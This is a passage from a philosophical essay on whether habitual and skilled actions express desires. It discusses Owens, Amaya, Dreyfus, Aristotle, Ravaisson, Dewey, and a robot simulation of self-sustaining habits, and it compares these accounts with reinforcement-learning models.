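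He contrasts habits with policies. A man who runs every day because he believes it will lengthen his life has a policy, and if he learns that running is more likely to give him a seizure, it no longer makes sense for him to continue it. A habit need not have a founding reason. Someone might go for a walk on Monday because the sun is out, on Tuesday to take his mind off work, and on Wednesday to escape a family row. By Friday he walks every day, and he can do so from habit even if none of the earlier reasons still applies.

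The example shows that a habit can originate in desires without continuing any one of them. The driver's habit came from a single, constant wish to get to work, so we can easily identify the desire it might be left over from. But the walker's habit came from three unrelated wishes, and there is no more reason to say that Friday's walk expresses one of them than another.

Owens still thinks that an intentional act must be responsive to some judgement of value, but the judgement can be about the habit instead of the act. Sarah tells the truth intentionally because she would not rely on the habit if she judged that truthfulness had no value. A defender of Raz could reply that a person who values truthfulness must see some good in each truthful act. Owens denies this because a trait may be worth having even if some displays of it have no value.

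Even if his cases succeed, they show only that people can intend something without seeing it as good, not that they can intend it without desiring it. On Michael Smith's theory, Sarah wants to tell the truth if she is disposed to do whatever she believes will achieve that. She seems to be, since she chooses her words with care and would presumably rephrase them if the author misheard her. If the sea carried off Chris's trunks, he would look for a towel. Their habits show a flexibility that the cached-value agent lacks, and on some theories this flexibility is enough for desire.

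### Slips

A group of Soviet soldiers landed in Cuba on a secret mission and marched off in perfect formation. Marching was part of being a good soldier at home, but in Cuba it could have exposed them. If habitual acts are intentional, it is hard to say what the soldiers were trying to do. Kalis and Ometto reply that the soldiers were arguably unaware that they were marching in formation, and if so, they were not doing it intentionally.

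Amaya thinks that this kind of reply concedes too much, because people who slip are usually carrying out an intention. For example, they write last year's date on a cheque in January, or return the rental truck just after moving house and then drive to their old address, even though they know what year it is and where they now live. He takes such cases to refute the common principle that when someone acts with an intention, her beliefs about how to achieve it guide what she does.

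Amaya's main example is the killing of Oscar Grant, whom the police officer Johannes Mehserle shot on a station platform in Oakland, California, on 1 January 2009. Mehserle had warned Grant that he would use his taser, then drew his gun and fired once. The prosecution argued that he killed Grant intentionally, and a court eventually convicted him of manslaughter. Working from the court record, Amaya takes Mehserle to have meant to use the taser. He adds that Mehserle's actual state of mind may have been somewhat different, and that calling the act a slip does not excuse it.

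The officer wore his gun on his right, next to his dominant hand, and his taser on his left. He had practised drawing the gun for many hours. His taser training had lasted about ten hours, and officers were not allowed to carry their guns during it, so he had never practised choosing between the two weapons.

Amaya asks which parts of shooting Grant the officer did intentionally. He drew the weapon from his right holster, held it in both hands and pulled the trigger, each in order to subdue Grant. His plan to use a taser shaped much of what he did, so unlike in the climber's case, the link between intention and movement was not accidental. He stepped back, as an officer using a taser has to, and fired once, although officers learn to fire a gun two or three times. His intention left one detail open, and his most practised routine determined it.

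Amaya argues that if the officer had simply believed, for a moment, that his taser was on the right, the belief would have shown itself in other ways. Since he knew that he carried the two weapons on opposite sides, he would have reached to the left if he had wanted his gun. Slips, by contrast, are isolated. They usually replace the right action with one the person has practised more, and people recognise them at once. Evidence doesn't prevent them either. The officers had been explicitly warned about confusing the two weapons, and Amaya thinks that retraining or a physical barrier works much better than a reminder.

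Amaya concludes that a habit can take the place of a belief. An agent who regularly carries out a certain kind of intention in a certain way has some reason to do so again, unless she thinks of a reason not to. Arpaly and Schroeder object that a habit has no content, so it can't show an action to be reasonable. Amaya answers that the habit doesn't have to be a premise in the agent's reasoning. It takes her straight from the intention to the action, as a default rule would, and the habit's past success makes that step generally reasonable.

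This suggests a new answer to what the driver wanted at the junction. She intended to drive to her sister's, and habit filled in the route. Her turn was then a failed attempt to get there, and it didn't express a second desire to go to the office. But Amaya ties each habit to a type of intention, and the driver had always made that turn when she intended to go to work. To connect the turn with the visit, we have to describe both intentions more broadly, perhaps as setting off somewhere by car in the morning. If we may always broaden the description until it fits, we can find an intention behind any slip.

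Slips also raise a problem for Kalis and Ometto. In *The Argument from Slips*, Amaya (2015) compares slips to perceptual illusions and uses them to argue against views of action inspired by Wittgenstein. A slip can seem to the agent just like success, as an illusion can seem just like accurate perception. Asked why he was drawing that weapon, the officer would presumably have said that he was going to tase Grant, just as he would have with the taser in his hand. But drawing from his right-side holster was not a means of tasing Grant. Kalis and Ometto say that agents can't be wrong about the means and ends of their own actions. To keep that claim, they would have to deny that he drew from that holster intentionally, although he did so deftly and for a purpose.

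### Hidden goals

Psychologists disagree about whether a goal causes every habitual slip. In an example from Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska (2020), a professor walks towards a door he has used for years, although he knows that it is closed for renovation. They hold that specific goals drive all human action, including habits. On their theory, the professor still has the goal of using the old door, and it briefly overrides his new goal. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, reply that the familiar path triggers his response directly, and that he begins to pursue a goal only when he reaches the barrier. They also argue that no experiment could refute Kruglanski and Szumowska's theory, because whenever researchers rule out one goal, the theory's defenders can suggest another.

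In the stale popcorn study, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema kept eating it there, and neither hunger nor liking for the popcorn explained why. Jan De Houwer suggested that these people valued eating popcorn as part of seeing a film. Wood and colleagues answer that they should then have reported liking the stale popcorn more, and they did not. But a person can value eating popcorn at a film without liking the popcorn they are given. In a second study, people watched music videos in a darkened meeting room, and even those with a strong cinema habit ate less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh. Wood and colleagues attribute this to the missing cinema cues. De Houwer's explanation predicts the same result, because these people were not watching a film.

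An experiment with an arbitrary cue provides stronger evidence. Hungry participants learned to choose carrots whenever a certain abstract image appeared, and some practiced much more than others. When they later chose between carrots and M&Ms, those with more practice were more likely to choose carrots when the image was on the screen than when it was not. Those with less practice tended to choose M&Ms either way. It is hard to see what goal the image could have activated, other than doing what one usually does when it appears, and positing that goal would only redescribe the habit.

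Wood and colleagues also cite Hardwick and colleagues' finding that, after the correct keys had changed, people in a hurry reverted to the ones they had practised. Kruglanski and Szumowska could say that these people also had a goal, to respond in time. That goal explains why they pressed a key at all, but not why they pressed the old key rather than the new one. As with Clyde, a goal and a habit can explain different things about the same act.

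Wood and colleagues would accept much of this, because they deny that behaviour must be either wholly goal-directed or wholly independent of goals. They reanalysed data on slips that had seemed to show that habits depend on goals, and found that habitual responses became active whatever the person's goals were, but that people could also perform them while pursuing a goal. The first finding counts against the claim that a habit needs a goal to activate it. It is compatible with Amaya's claim that people who slip are acting on an intention, as long as he doesn't say that the habit needs the intention to become active.

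### Doing it on purpose and wanting the result

Even if the driver turned on purpose, it doesn't follow that she wanted to be at the office. An action can be intentional under one description and not under another, as the shooting in Oakland was if Amaya is right, and the driver's action may have been intentional only as "taking this turn." To show that she desired some end, we have to say what she turned for.

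Wood and colleagues hold that a habit need only have had a goal in the past. They say that a habit of wearing a seat belt can be aligned with the goal of safety, because it makes the wearer safer, even though no such goal becomes active when she reaches for the belt. This supports the view that a habit originates in a desire, but not the claim that a present desire backs it. Owens's example of the walker shows that the origin may not supply a single desire either. According to Owens, all that backs a habit now is the agent's readiness to drop it if she comes to think it worthless.

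Railton, Arpaly, and Kruglanski and Szumowska all support the reading on which a present desire backs the habit, and they rely on attitudes or goals that the agent may not know she has. In Kalis and Ometto's account, the agent knows her present aim, but they don't claim that the habit would end if she stopped wanting what she aims at. In Amaya's account, the agent also has a present intention, but it backs what she set out to do, and in a slip her habit leads her to do something else.

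None of these writers says that the stored tendency is itself a desire. Hornett comes closest because he holds that the habit supplies its own motive, but that motive is to do the usual thing. On his account, the driver would have wanted to take the usual turn without wanting anything at the end of the road. Only Kruglanski and Szumowska's theory clearly implies that she had the goal of reaching the office that Saturday, because it assumes that every action has a goal.

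## Skilled action without a represented goal

Railton, Amaya, and Kalis and Ometto explain the purpose of a habitual action by the agent's reason, intention or aim. Maurice Merleau-Ponty held that much purposeful action requires none of these. Hubert Dreyfus defends this view in *Intelligence without representation* (2002), arguing that neither learning nor skilled action requires representations in the mind or brain. If a person can act for a purpose without representing it, perhaps she can also want something without representing it. The lever agent might then want pellets even though it keeps no record of them.

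### Stepping back from a painting

Merleau-Ponty observed that every picture in a gallery has a best distance from which to see it. Suppose a visitor deep in conversation comes round a corner and finds herself a metre from a large canvas. She sees it as too close, because she can make out the brushstrokes but can't take in the whole. She feels a slight tension and steps back. The tension eases, so she takes another step, and she stops when both the whole and the parts are clear. She didn't choose a distance in advance, and she couldn't say afterwards how far away she had stood.

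Dreyfus describes this as a tendency to get a "maximal grip" on one's situation, and he finds it in tennis too. A beginner may have to try to keep her racket perpendicular to the court. An expert absorbed in a game feels her arm drawn into position, at an angle she may not be aware of, and senses only whether she is getting closer to a good stroke. Her action is "purposive without the agent entertaining a purpose".

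The philosopher John Searle holds that people can tell acting from being moved, for instance by an electrode in the brain, only because when they act, they experience an intention as causing the movement. Dreyfus replies that an absorbed player experiences the situation as drawing the movement out of her. He still counts the movement as her action, because she could stop if she chose to and because it responds to the situation as she experiences it.

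It may still seem mysterious that the gallery visitor ends up in the right place. A player of hot and cold can find a hidden object without knowing where it is, but only because someone who does know tells her when she is getting warmer. Nobody does this for the gallery visitor. Dreyfus looks for an answer in the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman. On this theory, past successes and failures change the connections between neurons, so that a familiar situation puts the brain somewhere on a landscape of higher and lower energy. The brain tends towards lower energy, as a ball rolls downhill, and the movements it causes on the way bring the person closer to the best position. The brain doesn't have to represent the lowest point, because the slope determines the direction of change.

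A simple formula shows how much this explains. Suppose the visitor's tension at a distance of d metres is

T = |d − 3|

At one metre the tension is 2, at two metres it is 1, at three it is 0, and at four it is 1 again. If she keeps moving in whichever direction reduces the tension, she will end up three metres away without having the number 3 in mind. But the number is in the formula, and something in her brain and body has to make the tension vanish at three metres rather than five. Dreyfus accepts that the brain state could count as a representation in a very weak sense, since it incorporates past experience and leads to action on that basis. A cached value is also a representation by that standard.

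### Learning machines as models of skill

Hubert Dreyfus was a well-known critic of artificial intelligence, but he found some of its methods, including neural networks, promising as models of skill. In his introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he explains that training changes a network's connections without storing any particular case. One network, NETtalk, learned to read text aloud, yet researchers who trained it from different random starting points found no consistent set of features inside it. Dreyfus took this as evidence that a skill doesn't depend on a theory of its subject. However, a person had to supply such a network with the correct answers, so he thought the intelligence really belonged to the trainer.

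Reinforcement learning works without being given the correct answers. Dreyfus's example is a device that learns the shortest route across a city without drawing a map. For each intersection, it stores the best direction found so far and an estimate of the distance left to go. Suppose the estimate at one intersection is ten blocks, and the device goes one block north to an intersection where the estimate is seven. The route north now looks like eight blocks, so the device lowers its estimate for the first intersection and becomes more likely to go north from there next time. Dreyfus thought this fitted human skill well, because people learn most skills by trial and error, and experts can often judge at a glance how good a situation is without being able to say why.

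Dreyfus called reinforcement learning "a small step in the right direction" but named several problems, including how a learner can respond sensibly to new situations and recognise which features of a situation matter. A baseball manager, for example, may have to decide whether to use a batter who has a low average overall, a higher one in day games and a lower one against left-handed pitchers. He can't determine which average to go by just by collecting more statistics. Dreyfus expected little progress on such problems in the foreseeable future. Machine learning has since advanced far more than he expected, and researchers have found networks that plan.

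His remaining objection, which doesn't depend on that forecast, is that a programmer has to write the rule that assigns rewards, whereas people need no such rule because their "needs, desires, and emotions" tell them directly whether they are acting appropriately. On this view, as on Arpaly and Schroeder's, desire lies in what makes an outcome count as a success. The trained response is a product of desire, and the comparison with reinforcement learning doesn't show that the response is itself a desire.

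The 2002 article repeats the point in terms of the body. In reinforcement learning the researcher defines success, but for an agent in the world success depends on satisfaction. Dreyfus says that a network with no front or back, no preferred way of moving and no emotional response to failure would be very unlikely to classify things as similar in the way people do. He uses networks only to explain how past experience can shape a response, and turns to Freeman's theory to explain how a person is drawn towards a better position. So even on his account, a network that simply turns situations into responses doesn't explain the visitor's tension.

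His brother makes a stronger claim. Stuart Dreyfus (2014), in *System 0*, argues that the brain produces skilled coping by model-free learning of the kind called actor-critic, in which an actor selects movements and a critic estimates how well things will go from here. An expert outfielder running to catch a ball responds to the angle at which he sees it and to his own speed and direction. He doesn't have to work out where the ball will land. During training, the critic's changing estimates tell the actor which steps helped:

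error = reward during the step + critic's value after it − critic's value before it

Suppose a catch gives a reward of 1 and nothing before it gives any reward. If the critic assigns a value of 0.6 to the fielder's present position and 0.8 to the position one step to the left, the error when he steps left is 0 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and he becomes more likely to step left when he is in the first position again.

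Stuart Dreyfus distinguishes skilled action from habit, which he says lacks a "perspective". He uses the word for whatever makes some features of a situation stand out, and notes that others call it a goal, a task or a sense of the situation. If a ball is going to land out of a baseball fielder's reach, the fielder's perspective changes, and the wall and the runners on base begin to matter. Dreyfus admits that nobody has explained in detail how perspectives work together with the learning system. His account therefore includes something much like a goal that model-free learning does not explain.

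### Being drawn as a way of wanting

Someone who wanted to extend these ideas to desire could argue as follows:

1. A person can act purposively because she is drawn towards a better state that she does not represent.
2. Being drawn towards a better state in this way is a way of wanting it.
3. So a person can want something without representing it.

The conclusion would contradict the view that an action expresses a desire only if the agent represents the outcome. Dreyfus is more cautious about attributing desires. He says an action should bring the world into line with "what we would want if we thought about it", which could mean that the absorbed player doesn't yet want anything in particular.

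The examples show that skilled people leave many details unrepresented, but not that they lack a represented goal. The visitor plausibly doesn't represent a distance of three metres, but that distance is only a means to seeing the painting better. If her friend asked why she had moved, she would probably say that she wanted to see the whole thing. Likewise, the tennis player may know nothing about the angle of her racket but still know that she is trying to return the ball.

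The philosopher John McDowell pressed a related objection in a published exchange with Dreyfus in 2007. Someone crossing a park may spontaneously catch a passing frisbee, and a dog might do the same. McDowell held that the person, unlike the dog, puts a concept of what she is doing into practice. She can say why she caught it, even if her only answer is that she felt like it. Dreyfus replied that being able to answer afterwards doesn't show that concepts were at work during the catch. He cited Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who began to miss easy throws but could still make hard ones when he had no time to think. McDowell can accept the example, because even if watching one's own arm spoils a throw, it doesn't follow that a good thrower has no idea what he is doing.

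One can also agree with Dreyfus about concepts and still reject the first premise. Webber (2002), in *Doing without representation*, points out that a representation need not be conceptual, so skilled action without concepts may still involve representation. Some of Dreyfus's claims about perception support this objection. He says that a person who sees something imperfectly already knows what would count as a better view of it, but need not know what the best position is. These claims are consistent if she perceives which change would be an improvement without perceiving where the improvement ends. But then her perception does present something about a better state, although it doesn't specify that state completely.

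Dreyfus's own comparisons count against the second premise. He likens the skilled body to a river, which flows downhill without representing the lowest point, and Merleau-Ponty likened it to a soap bubble, which becomes a sphere because each part responds to local forces. Neither the river nor the bubble wants anything. A defender can say that the visitor differs from them because she feels the tension and could resist it. That helps, but people also feel the need to sneeze and can sometimes hold it back, and we don't usually explain a sneeze by what the person wanted to achieve.

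The visitor's step looks more like wanting because the painting seems wrong to her as she now sees it. Oddie and Stampe, who think that to desire something is for it to appear good, could say that a more distant view appears good to her. But this defends the second premise by weakening the first, since if the view appears good to her, she represents it in some way. Without that appearance, all that remains is a push in a certain direction, which is much more like the river.

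The tension may also depend on a desire she already has. Suppose the visitor is a restorer who has come to inspect a crack in the paint. Standing a metre away now feels right, or even too far, although the canvas and her eyesight are the same. The distance that produces tension has changed because she wants to see something different. Her steps do express a desire, and without deliberation, but the desire explains the tension and so can't consist in it.

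### Thought and prediction in skill

Other philosophers think Dreyfus underestimates how much experts control what they do. Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain argue that practice makes the details of a movement automatic and leaves thought free to deal with the wider situation, so the two kinds of control work together. Ellen Fridland argues that skilled people control their actions through strategy and attention as well as movement. Dreyfus holds that people deliberate only when their coping is blocked, so he could reply that his critics are describing such interruptions. But a tennis player may start hitting to the corners because she sees that her opponent is tiring, even though nothing has blocked her and her movements may be as fluent as before.

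Research on movement also gives reason to doubt that motor skill is model-free at all. Feedback from the eyes and limbs arrives too late to guide a fast movement, so most researchers think that the brain predicts the results of its own commands. In an experiment by Pietro Mazzoni and John Krakauer, people moved a cursor towards a target while a computer rotated its path by 45 degrees. The experimenters told them to compensate by aiming at a neighbouring target 45 degrees the other way. This worked at once, but over the following attempts their movements drifted and they began to miss, even though they were still trying to hit the target. A system that learned only from success should have kept the successful strategy. The drift makes sense if the motor system was correcting the gap between where the cursor went and where it predicted the cursor would go.

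Prediction may matter less in long practice. Simulated learners that learn only from how well each attempt went can match people's gradual improvement over thousands of trials at throwing and cursor-control tasks, although people begin much better than learners that start from random movements. Predicting where one's hand will go is also very different from representing what one wants. So the motor evidence doesn't refute Dreyfus's description of what skill feels like, but it does count against using that description to defend the lever agent, which makes no predictions about the results of its actions.

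The visitor and the lever agent also respond differently to change. Suppose she gets new glasses and now sees large paintings best from two metres. If the tension she feels guides her, she will stop at two metres the first time she wears them, because the view is clear there. A cached value for stepping back to three metres would adjust only slowly, as the lever agent's value for pressing did. Stuart Dreyfus concedes that the system he describes isn't designed to cope immediately with changes that make past learning inappropriate. He also says emotion supplies the reward that trains a skill but plays no role in performing it. If he is right, either the visitor's tension isn't an emotion or her step isn't the kind of skill he describes.

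### Habits that work together

Douskos treats skill and habit as different kinds of disposition, but they may be less distinct than that. Miyahara, Ransom and Gallagher (2020) note in *What the situation affords* that for both Merleau-Ponty and the American philosopher John Dewey, habit is a general bodily responsiveness to the world, not rote repetition. If ordinary habits are flexible in this way, comparing them with skills might still help to show that they express desires.

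Miyahara and Robertson, in *The Pragmatic Intelligence of Habits*, ask how habitual actions can seem automatic when a person driving to work from habit adjusts to different traffic every morning. They call behaviour intelligent if it fits the agent's goals, needs or social norms to the situation, whether or not she reasons about it. They reject Jason Stanley's proposal that a habit is a belief so settled that the person treats it as certain. Even if a driver firmly believes that she should stay two seconds behind the car in front, that belief doesn't specify how hard to press the brake.

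Miyahara and Robertson think Hubert Dreyfus comes closer, because he explains how habit can shape what a person perceives. But they object that his account is "single-minded", since it describes a person whom the situation draws into one course of action. A good driver also looks out for what might happen and may see several things she could do. Miyahara and Robertson follow Dewey in explaining this by how habits work together. A newcomer to a university campus who knows only the way from the bus stop to her office finds every other path meaningless. Once she also habitually goes to the library and the coffee shop, she sees where each path leads and where other people are heading. A driver turning at a junction as another car approaches may notice that she could speed up or wait, and a habit of caution can settle which she does without her weighing the options. The environment also helps,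 since traffic lights signal when to stop.

On this account, habits become unintelligent when they operate in isolation from other habits or in surroundings that make one response too easy. For example, someone who checks her phone whenever she sees it has a habit poorly integrated with her other habits, and constant notifications strengthen it.

This is a convincing description of everyday driving, but it doesn't show that cached values can produce the flexibility it describes. If the lever agent had a thousand cached values for a thousand situations, it could deal with far more than a single lever, but each value would be as slow to reflect the agent's illness as the value for pressing was. Miyahara and Robertson also understand habit very broadly. They say habitual smokers are disposed to want a cigarette and to do whatever they need to get one. A habit of that sort can plainly express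 a desire, because wanting is already part of it. Like Henden's addict who finds a new dealer, such a smoker is flexible in a way that a cached value is not.

The woman who turned towards her old office shows both kinds of habit. Her flexible handling of the traffic served her desire that morning to drive safely with her passenger. But her choice of road came from a habit working in isolation, and her skill in making the turn is no evidence that she wanted to go to her old office.

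## Habit as trained desire in Aristotle and his successors

Practice sometimes changes what a person likes. Someone who takes up swimming on her doctor's orders may find after a few months that she misses it when the pool closes. But a woman can also drive the same road for six years without liking it any more than she did at first. Ryle and Pollard described habits by how people carry them out, mindlessly or automatically, which leaves open what repetition does to a person's likes and dislikes. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle treats changing those likes and dislikes as the purpose of a good upbringing.

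### Learning to enjoy the right things

Book 2 of the *Ethics* opens with the claim that moral virtue comes from habit, not nature. A stone falls by nature, and nobody could train it to rise by throwing it into the air ten thousand times. People acquire virtues as they acquire crafts, by practising before they are any good. They become lyre players by playing the lyre, and they become just by acting justly. Practice can also go wrong, since playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones.

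Such practice produces a *hexis*, a settled disposition or state of character. In chapter 5, Aristotle distinguishes it from passions, such as appetite, anger and fear, and from the mere capacity to feel them. A hexis makes a person stand well or badly towards her passions. Someone whose anger is always too violent or too weak, for example, stands badly towards anger. A hexis therefore shapes which desires a person has, how strong they are and when she has them, but is not itself another desire.

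Aristotle says that the pleasure or pain a person takes in acting is a sign of their character (Book 2, chapter 3, 1104b). Suppose two men at a dinner each refuse a third glass of wine. One wants it and has to hold himself back, while the other has had enough and is happy to stop. Aristotle explains the difference in Book 7, chapter 9 (1151b34–1152a3). Neither man acts against reason for the sake of bodily pleasure, but the self-controlled man has bad desires and the temperate man does not. Aristotle also describes two kinds of people who would drink the wine, one against his own judgement and the other in line with it.

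| Character | Wants the third glass | Thinks he should have it | Drinks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperate | No | No | No |
| Self-controlled | Yes | No | No |
| Lacking self-control | Yes | No | Yes |
| Intemperate | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An observer who only counted glasses could not tell the first two men apart. Aristotle explains the difference earlier, in Book 1, chapter 13, where he says that the desiring part of the soul can listen to reason as a child listens to a father. This part obeys reason in the self-controlled person, but agrees with it in the temperate person.

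Habituation as Aristotle describes it can be roughly compared to the update rule for cached values. Reward learning changes Q, the stored value of an action, and takes the reward, r, as given. Aristotle's habituation also changes r, because the temperate man has come to enjoy moderation and no longer gets much pleasure from excess. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, which locates desires in whatever produces r, this is a change in desire itself. The lever agent's desires don't change this way, since no amount of practice at pressing the lever would have made it like pellets more or less.

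### Choosing the act for its own sake

Aristotle raises a puzzle about habituation in Book 2, chapter 4 of the Nicomachean Ethics. If people become just by doing just acts, it seems they must already be just to do them. He answers that someone can write a grammatical sentence by luck, or because someone else told him what to write, without being a grammarian. Likewise, a person can do a just act without doing it as a just person does. For that, she must know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchangeable character.

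Chapter 6 adds that virtue lies in a mean between too much and too little, and that the right amount is whatever a person of practical wisdom would decide on. Practical wisdom, or *phronesis*, is the ability to reason well about what to do. A man brought up to enjoy giving has a generous desire, but he doesn't yet have the full virtue if he still gives too much, or gives to someone who will use the money to do harm.

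These are conditions for virtue, and wanting something requires much less. Aristotle lists appetite among the passions, says that people feel anger and fear without choosing to, and notes that animals feel pleasure too. He argues that acting well takes knowledge and choice, but he doesn't say in these chapters that wanting does, so they don't support the view that only foresight expresses desire.

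### How much a learner has to understand

Scholars disagree about how the learner gets from doing just acts to enjoying them. Myles Burnyeat argued in an influential 1980 essay that a person can appreciate what makes virtuous acts enjoyable in themselves only by learning to enjoy them, which takes time and practice. On his reading, Aristotle's lectures are for people who already want to act well and need to understand why they should.

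Harley, in *The Goal of Habituation in Aristotle*, describes "intellectualist" readings on which habituation already engages the rational part of the soul. On this view, the learner comes to recognise that an act is noble and to take pleasure in its nobility, and practical reason later explains why it is noble. Harley rejects these readings in favour of a "neo-mechanical" account. However, *Aristotle on the nature of ethos and ethismos* argues that calling habituation non-rational is misleading, because habituation consists of activity, and activity can develop many psychological capacities.

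In *Aristotle on the Necessity of Habituation*, Margaret Hampson (2021) argues that in chapter 4's puzzle, Aristotle is defending the need for practice against the idea that virtue is nothing more than virtuous action. If that were true, a person who did one just act would already be just and would need no further practice. Most scholars instead take him to be explaining how a learner without virtue could perform virtuous acts at all.

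Some interpreters of Aristotle hold that a learner must act from virtuous motives to become virtuous. Hampson replies in her later paper, *The Learner's Motivation and the Structure of Habituation in Aristotle* (2022), that practising virtuous acts can itself transform a learner's motives, because doing such an act lets the learner discover something that she could not learn by watching others do it.

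A girl might lend her bicycle to a friend only because her father told her to. She sees how pleased the friend is, finds she enjoys having caused it, and offers the bicycle herself the next week. If Hampson is right, the girl did not need a generous motive at the start. But she did need to notice what she had enjoyed. A cached value for lending the bicycle could not have given her a reason to lend the friend her skates too. So even a reading on which the beginner needs little understanding may require more than model-free learning provides, at least if the end result is a desire to please one's friends.

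### Control and routine

Few neuroscientists use "habit" to mean anything like a hexis. Bernacer and Murillo (2014), in *The Aristotelian conception of habit and its contribution to human neuroscience*, trace the scientific concept to the psychologist William James. In 1890 James described even the most complex habits as chains of discharges in the nerve centres, each setting off the next. He drew on associationism, the doctrine that the mind builds complex states by linking simple ones. Later researchers defined habits by the devaluation test.

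Bernacer and Murillo object that this makes goal-directed habits impossible by definition, although people plainly have them, such as tying their shoelaces. They also think researchers have taken a one-sided view of James. He said that habit simplifies the movements needed to achieve a result, and he liked to use musicians as examples. They say his successors paid more attention to his examples of slips, such as the man who winds his watch in the daytime because he has taken off his waistcoat.

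They distinguish two kinds of habit, rather than drawing the usual contrast between habits and goal-directed actions. A habit-as-learning increases a person's control over what she does, while a habit-as-routine makes her behaviour more rigid. A good pianist no longer has to think about her fingers, so she can attend to the expression of the piece, and she can recombine what she has practised when she improvises. She can also attend to her fingers again if something goes wrong. A pianist who has only drilled fixed sequences can play little else. Lombo and Giménez-Amaya (2014), in *The unity and the stability of human behavior*, similarly distinguish the stability of a habit, which leaves room for new actions, from the rigidity of an automatism.

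Routines can also persist when control fails. Bernacer and Murillo cite the Italian psychiatrist Leonardo Bianchi, who removed parts of monkeys' frontal lobes. One monkey had a habit of jumping on to a window ledge and calling to its companions. After the operation it still jumped but no longer called. Bianchi concluded that the sight of the window still set off the jump but that the purpose had gone. He may have been right, but the monkey could also have stopped calling because the operation damaged its interest in company or its ability to call. Bernacer and Murillo explain slips similarly, as a temporary separation of a habit from its goal. Their example is a driver who sets out for a friend's party and arrives at the office.

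A psychologist could fairly reply that the devaluation test was only meant to identify routines, and that calling them habits does no harm as long as everyone knows the definition. But a psychologist who says this accepts that results about routines do not automatically extend to pianists or to people of good character.

Bernacer and Murillo use Aristotle less convincingly when they equate good habits with control and bad ones with rigidity. The intemperate man in the table thinks he should pursue his pleasures, and he may do so ingeniously, for example by finding a bar that stays open late. His habit is bad because he wants the wrong things. For Aristotle, control and desire can therefore vary separately. A habit that gives someone more control may help her get what she wants without making her want the activity itself, as when a reluctant typist becomes fluent.

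Bernacer and Murillo connect habit and desire through enjoyment. They say that a good habit lets people act more easily, more efficiently and with more pleasure, and give the example of a new runner who at first finds every outing painful. They suggest that brain scans might distinguish two kinds of habit, because a habit-as-learning should engage the reward system both before and after the action, while a routine should mainly engage the system behind "wanting". This is a research proposal, not a result, but it would at least test whether a habit had changed what a person enjoys.

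### From effort to inclination

Aristotle's hexis shapes desires without being one. In *Of Habit* (1838), the French philosopher Félix Ravaisson brought habit and desire closer together. He started from the observation that repetition has opposite effects on what people undergo and what they do. A smell encountered every day fades, whereas a movement made every day becomes easier. He thought that as the effort diminishes, an inclination replaces it, and in time this inclination arises before the person wills the movement. Ravaisson extended this to morality. Someone who regularly helps the sick may feel less pity than she did at first, but she becomes readier to help and takes more joy in it.

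Growing ease does not by itself amount to wanting. A woman who has typed the same password for years can type it effortlessly, and her fingers may start on it before she remembers that she has changed it. Her inclination anticipates her will, but she has no wish to enter the old password. Ravaisson's answer was that the goal remains when effort disappears. In deliberate action, a person has an idea of the goal and then carries it out. Habit gradually closes the gap between the idea and its execution until the goal is present in the movement itself. This describes the experienced nurse well, but it seems wrong for the password, because the movement now hinders the woman's goal of logging in. At most, it preserves a goal that she had before.

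The American philosopher John Dewey went further in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), claiming that all habits are "demands for certain kinds of activity" and that they form people's effective desires. He rejected the picture of habits as tools lying in a box until someone decides to use them, and he thought bad habits showed most clearly that it was wrong. A gambler or a heavy drinker does things that he is ashamed of and has resolved not to do. Dewey thought the habit could override the man's resolution only because it was so much a part of him.

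If a habit is a demand, it should be possible to leave it unmet. Suppose ice keeps a regular runner indoors for a week. She grows restless, runs up and down the stairs, and looks up a gym's opening hours. She evidently wants to run, or at least to exert herself, and she may want nothing further from it. This would be a desire for an activity, like the wish to hum. But if an experimenter takes away the lever, the cached-value agent just grooms itself. Dewey's description therefore fits only some habits. He could apply it to all of them only because he used "habit" for general sensitivities and preferences as well as for repeated acts, and a standing preference for an activity is already close to a desire.

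### A robot that repeats itself

Dewey did not explain how a habit could come to demand its own repetition. Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, built a simulation in which something similar happens without any reward. They compare it to a path across a field, where people walk because the grass is thin and keep it thin by walking there.

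The simulation treats the robot's condition at each moment as a point in a space whose dimensions are its sensor readings and motor settings. As the robot moves, the program adds nodes along its route through this space. Each node records the robot's position in the space, how its sensors and motors were changing, and a weight. When the robot comes near old nodes again, they adjust its motors so that it tends to change as it did before and to return to conditions it has already been in. Nearer and heavier nodes have more influence.

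A node's weight starts at 0, its neutral value, and changes over time according to the rule

rate of change of weight = −1 + 10 × closeness

where closeness is 1 when the robot is exactly at the node's position and nearly 0 when it is far away. Suppose the robot moves in a loop that brings it to a certain node for one unit of time per lap. To keep the sum simple, let closeness be 0 for the rest of the lap. The node gains 9 during the visit and loses 1 in every other unit. If a lap takes 8 units, the node gains 2 per lap and the loop becomes more firmly established. If a lap takes 12 units, the node loses 2 per lap and the loop weakens. With the settings that Egbert and Barandiaran chose, a node that the robot never revisits keeps only about 15 percent of its initial influence after 1,000 units.

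In the first experiment, a separate program moved a robot back and forth along a line on one side of a light for 20 units of time. When the nodes took over, the robot kept moving back and forth at about the same speed and distance from the light. The experimenters later moved it back to its starting place, and it soon returned to the same pattern. Next they trained robots with two wheels and two light sensors, some to head straight for the light, some to approach it in a wiggling line and some to avoid it. The robots kept these patterns after training for longer than the nodes would have remained effective without further visits.

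In the last experiment, the experimenters gave an untrained robot 5,000 nodes from random walks and let it run from random starting places. It fell into a few repeated patterns, such as circling the light in a square with rounded corners. Other robots settled into patterns that kept them away from the light. Some habits did not last. For example, one robot turned in tight loops that drifted towards the light until different nodes began controlling it.

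Egbert and Barandiaran conclude that a habit includes both something stored inside an agent and the behaviour and surroundings that sustain it, much as a flow of matter and energy sustains a living thing. The model shows that repetition alone can produce stable, organised behaviour that recovers from a disturbance. It goes further than the repetition model of Miller and colleagues in one respect, because nobody has to supply a list of actions for the robot to repeat.

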